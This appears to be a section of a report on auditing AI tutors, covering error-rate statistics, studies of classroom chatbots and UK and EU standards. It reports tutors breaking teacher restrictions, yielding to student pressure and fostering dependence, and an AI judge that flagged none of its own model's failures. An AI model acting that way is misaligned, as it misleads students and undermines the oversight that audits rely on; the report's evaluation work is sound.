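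The average gap between prediction and score can hide large prediction errors. Suppose half the students predict 90% and get 60%, while the other half predict 40% and get 70%. The average prediction and the average score are both 65%, but every student's prediction was off by 30 points. The audit should report the average size of these errors as well as whether students tend to predict too high. It should also report results separately for topics the tutor got wrong, because students who feel sure about those topics have the same illusion of understanding that the misleading force video produced.

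### Asking the same question again

A tutor that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. If its errors are random and it answers correctly 97% of the time, it has about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of being right five times in a row. If 30 students each ask the question once, the chance that they all get a correct answer is about 40%.

An auditor should ask each question several times and vary the wording as students do, with misspellings, half-remembered terms or a wrong guess. If the tutor reads diagrams, some questions should include them. The auditor should also check whether the tutor expresses the same confidence each time, because a tutor that calls a claim certain for one student and doubtful for the next is misleading at least one of them.

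Repeating a question won't expose an error the tutor makes every time, as GPT-5.1 did on two questions about force. Only someone who knows the right answer or looks it up can catch such an error.

### How many messages to check

If a tutor's error rate is *p*, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 messages contains no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. An auditor who checks 3,000 messages and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. For other large samples with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of messages checked gives the approximate upper limit.

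At an error rate of 0.1%, the tutor would still send about 1,000 wrong messages in every million. If the auditor finds errors, the upper limit on the true rate is higher. For example, the five errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

This calculation is valid only if the checkers catch every error. If they catch only half, finding none in 3,000 messages puts the limit at about 0.2%. The messages should also come from many conversations, because one misunderstanding can cause errors throughout a conversation. Finding no errors overall is also weak evidence about any one topic. If only 60 of the 3,000 messages were about electric circuits, the auditor could conclude only that the error rate for circuits was below about 5%.

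### What chatbots do in real courses

An auditor also needs records of real use, because problems may arise that no test was designed to find. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, examined 900 conversations that users, mostly students, had with 35 chatbots. College and university teachers had set up the chatbots by writing instructions for them. An AI judge looked for 29 kinds of failure, including these:

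| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher required | 53.8% |
| Overloaded the user with information or questions | 37.1% |
| Didn't explain its role and limits | 33.4% |
| Broke a restriction the teacher had set | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Gave away the answer too early | 8.6% |

Incorrect content appeared in 10.1% of conversations. A typical conversation had seven messages, about half of them from the chatbot, so if errors were spread evenly, roughly 3% of the chatbots' messages would contain one. That is about 20 times LearnLM's rate, though the two studies covered different subjects and used different methods to find errors. Only four of the 35 chatbots taught science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so the rate for science tutors could be quite different.

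Failure rates also varied a lot between the 35 chatbots, even though most ran on Anthropic's Claude models. One gave away answers early in about 54% of its 113 conversations. An auditor therefore needs to test each tutor separately, with the teacher's instructions in place, rather than approve the underlying model once.

Liu and colleagues then wrote extra instructions to prevent the six most common failures. The modified chatbots introduced themselves, asked for one thing at a time, checked their claims against the available evidence and kept a list of what the teacher wanted students to do. The researchers randomly assigned 200 college students to the original or modified version of one of ten chatbots.

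The extra instructions cut the share of conversations with incorrect content from 10.3% to 2.1%, and the share with too much information from 39.7% to 7.6%. The modified chatbots still skipped required steps in 32.2% of conversations. They also gave answers away too early in 9.8%, up from 6.0%. With 100 students in each group, that increase could easily be due to chance, but the researchers suspect a tradeoff, because a chatbot told to ask fewer questions may give the answer sooner. Fixing one problem can create another, so an auditor should repeat the whole audit after a fix instead of checking only what the developer changed.

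The students were paid to act as the chatbot's intended users, and nobody tested whether they learned more. The same AI judge scored both versions, so the measured fall in incorrect content also depends on how well that judge detects factual errors.

### Students who don't cooperate

Real students often don't follow the tutor's lead, although tests often assume they will. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to analyze 9,490 chats from five real deployments and four collections built for testing or training tutors. The judge scored how far students took up the tutor's questions and hints, from −1 (the student went their own way) to +1 (followed the tutor).

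In the four test collections, average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Real university students averaged 0.30 and 0.36 with two chatbots that were instructed to guide them with hints. A third such chatbot scored 0.68, but its developers had selected examples of effective use. Students averaged about zero with the two chatbots that had no such instructions.

Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing a tutor's hints isn't always harmful. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer. Audits should still include students who write "just tell me", because a tutor might drop its hedges along with its hints. The researchers describe one chat in which a chatbot kept guiding the student until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

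### Failures that build up over a conversation

Some problems are hard to see in a single reply. *SafeTutors* tests models in mathematics, physics and chemistry, using both single exchanges and conversations in which the student speaks five to eight times. One of its 11 categories of harm covers students who trust the tutor too much, become dependent on it or grow emotionally attached to it. On average, models failed in this category in 17.7% of single exchanges and 77.8% of longer conversations. GPT-5 mini's failure rate in physics rose from 8.7% to 92.9%.

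Those figures don't measure the effect of length alone, because the researchers wrote the longer conversations so that the student would gradually push the tutor toward a failure. Many real students won't do that. Ten of the 11 models were open models that newer ones have overtaken. But the results show that a tutor can do well on isolated questions and badly when a student keeps pushing.

Failures in the category that covers fabrication and misleading explanations fell from 60.5% to 11.9% in longer conversations. An auditor who looked only for false claims would have concluded that longer conversations made the models safer. Longer tests could also show whether a tutor maintains its earlier doubts. For example, a tutor that says "friction probably matters" in its second message may treat friction as established by its eighth.

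### Checking different groups of students

The same error rate can harm some students more than others. In Li's planted-error experiment, non-native English speakers were less likely to report the chatbot's mistakes, so an audit should give separate results for them.

In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether tutors also treat groups differently. They gave five tutors the same questions and the same simulated student, changing only the description of the student's background. The teaching varied more with first language or immigration than with gender or family income. More capable models weren't reliably more consistent. An auditor could use this method to test whether a tutor hedges less, or gives up a correction sooner, when told that a student is still learning English.

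### Who judges the tutor

No school could pay experts to read every conversation, so auditors will need AI judges for much of this work, but some of those judges miss a great deal. Kasneci and Kasneci had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge replies from tutors built on the same two models. GPT-5.2 found no cases of giving way among the 2,263 replies from the GPT-5.2 tutor, but people later identified 322.

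Across all the replies, GPT-5.2 flagged 120 of Claude's and none of its own, although the two tutors gave way about equally often. Kasneci and Kasneci think GPT-5.2 missed its own failures mainly because it was a lenient judge in general. It missed 200 of the 210 failures by Claude that people had confirmed. But people mostly reviewed replies on which the two judges had disagreed, which left out most of the failures that both had caught. The 120 replies GPT-5.2 flagged were more than a third of Claude's failures, so general leniency can't be the whole explanation. Auditors should at least avoid having a model judge itself.

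A judge can also look reliable overall without being good at the most important task, spotting factual errors. The judge in *EduWild* agreed closely with people across 29 kinds of failure on 45 test conversations. At the rate found in the full set, only four or five of those conversations would have contained incorrect content, which is too few to show whether the judge can spot it.

One remedy is to plant known errors among the answers the judge checks. Suppose the judge catches 60% of the planted errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct answers. If it flags 3% of the tutor's answers, the true error rate, *r*, satisfies 0.6*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*) = 0.03, so *r* is about 3.4%. If it flags 1%, false alarms alone could explain the result. Such a judge could not confirm that a tutor's error rate is below 0.1%, so people would have to check those answers.

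People are imperfect judges too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 people graded programming work using the same rubric. They hardly agreed with each other, and were inconsistent when they regraded the same work. Experts will probably agree more often about whether a scientific claim is true than about how good a piece of work is. Still, two experts should judge each claim separately, and the audit should report how often they disagreed.

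### What official standards require

England has standards that cover parts of such an audit. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, lists what the government expects of AI products in schools and colleges. The products should not flatter users or portray "absolute, or unjustified confidence". Suppliers should support their claims with evidence, test new versions before release and keep records of what users ask and how the product responds. Those records would give an auditor most of what they need to check claims.

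But the standards set no maximum error rate and no measure of calibration. Without such a measure, a supplier and a school could easily disagree about what counts as unjustified confidence. A supplier might argue that a disclaimer on every page is enough, even though general warnings do little to help people catch errors.

One of the standards also makes it slightly harder for a tutor to express doubt. The Department for Education wants products to avoid statements such as "I think" so that they don't seem human, but OpenAI recommends that phrase as one way to express uncertainty. A tutor could instead say "this answer may be wrong" or "the evidence for this is mixed", which may be better because it makes clear whether the doubt is about the tutor or the science.

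The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has stricter rules for AI systems that evaluate what students have learned, including when the results steer their learning. A tutor that marks work and chooses the next lesson would probably be covered, while one that only answers questions might not. Suppliers of the covered systems must state their accuracy in the instructions for use. That figure is useful, but it doesn't show a school whether the tutor sounds less sure when it is wrong.

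*Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the government is consulting on a scheme for England, which it would run itself, to certify that products meet safety requirements. The scheme could become compulsory if too few suppliers join. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools.

A certificate's value will depend on who does the checking. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, the EDDS Institute said that existing certification schemes rely heavily on suppliers' own documents, with little independent checking of how systems behave. Under such a scheme, a company could earn a certificate by having a policy against overconfidence, even if its tutor was overconfident with students. The government could instead require every supplier to publish independently measured error rates for its tutor's hedged and plain claims.
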